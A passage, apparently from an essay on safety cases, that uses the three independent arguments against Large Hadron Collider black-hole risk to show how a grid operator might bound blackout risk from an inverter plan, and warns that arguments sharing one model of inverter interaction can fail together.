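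Besides testing, independent arguments help most to justify trust in untested conditions. The Large Hadron Collider analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes, and all three would have to be wrong for there to be any danger. First, the black holes should evaporate almost at once. Second, if they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown them to be harmless. Third, if that was wrong too, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

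The operator could try the same approach. If it had two independent arguments for the 95% plan, each with a one in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in 10,000. If a blackout had a one in ten chance when both were flawed, this would add only one in 100,000 to the yearly risk, well within the limit. But a calculation from physics, a set of tested parts and a list of rival theories could all use the same description of how inverters affect one another, so an error in that description would make all three fail.
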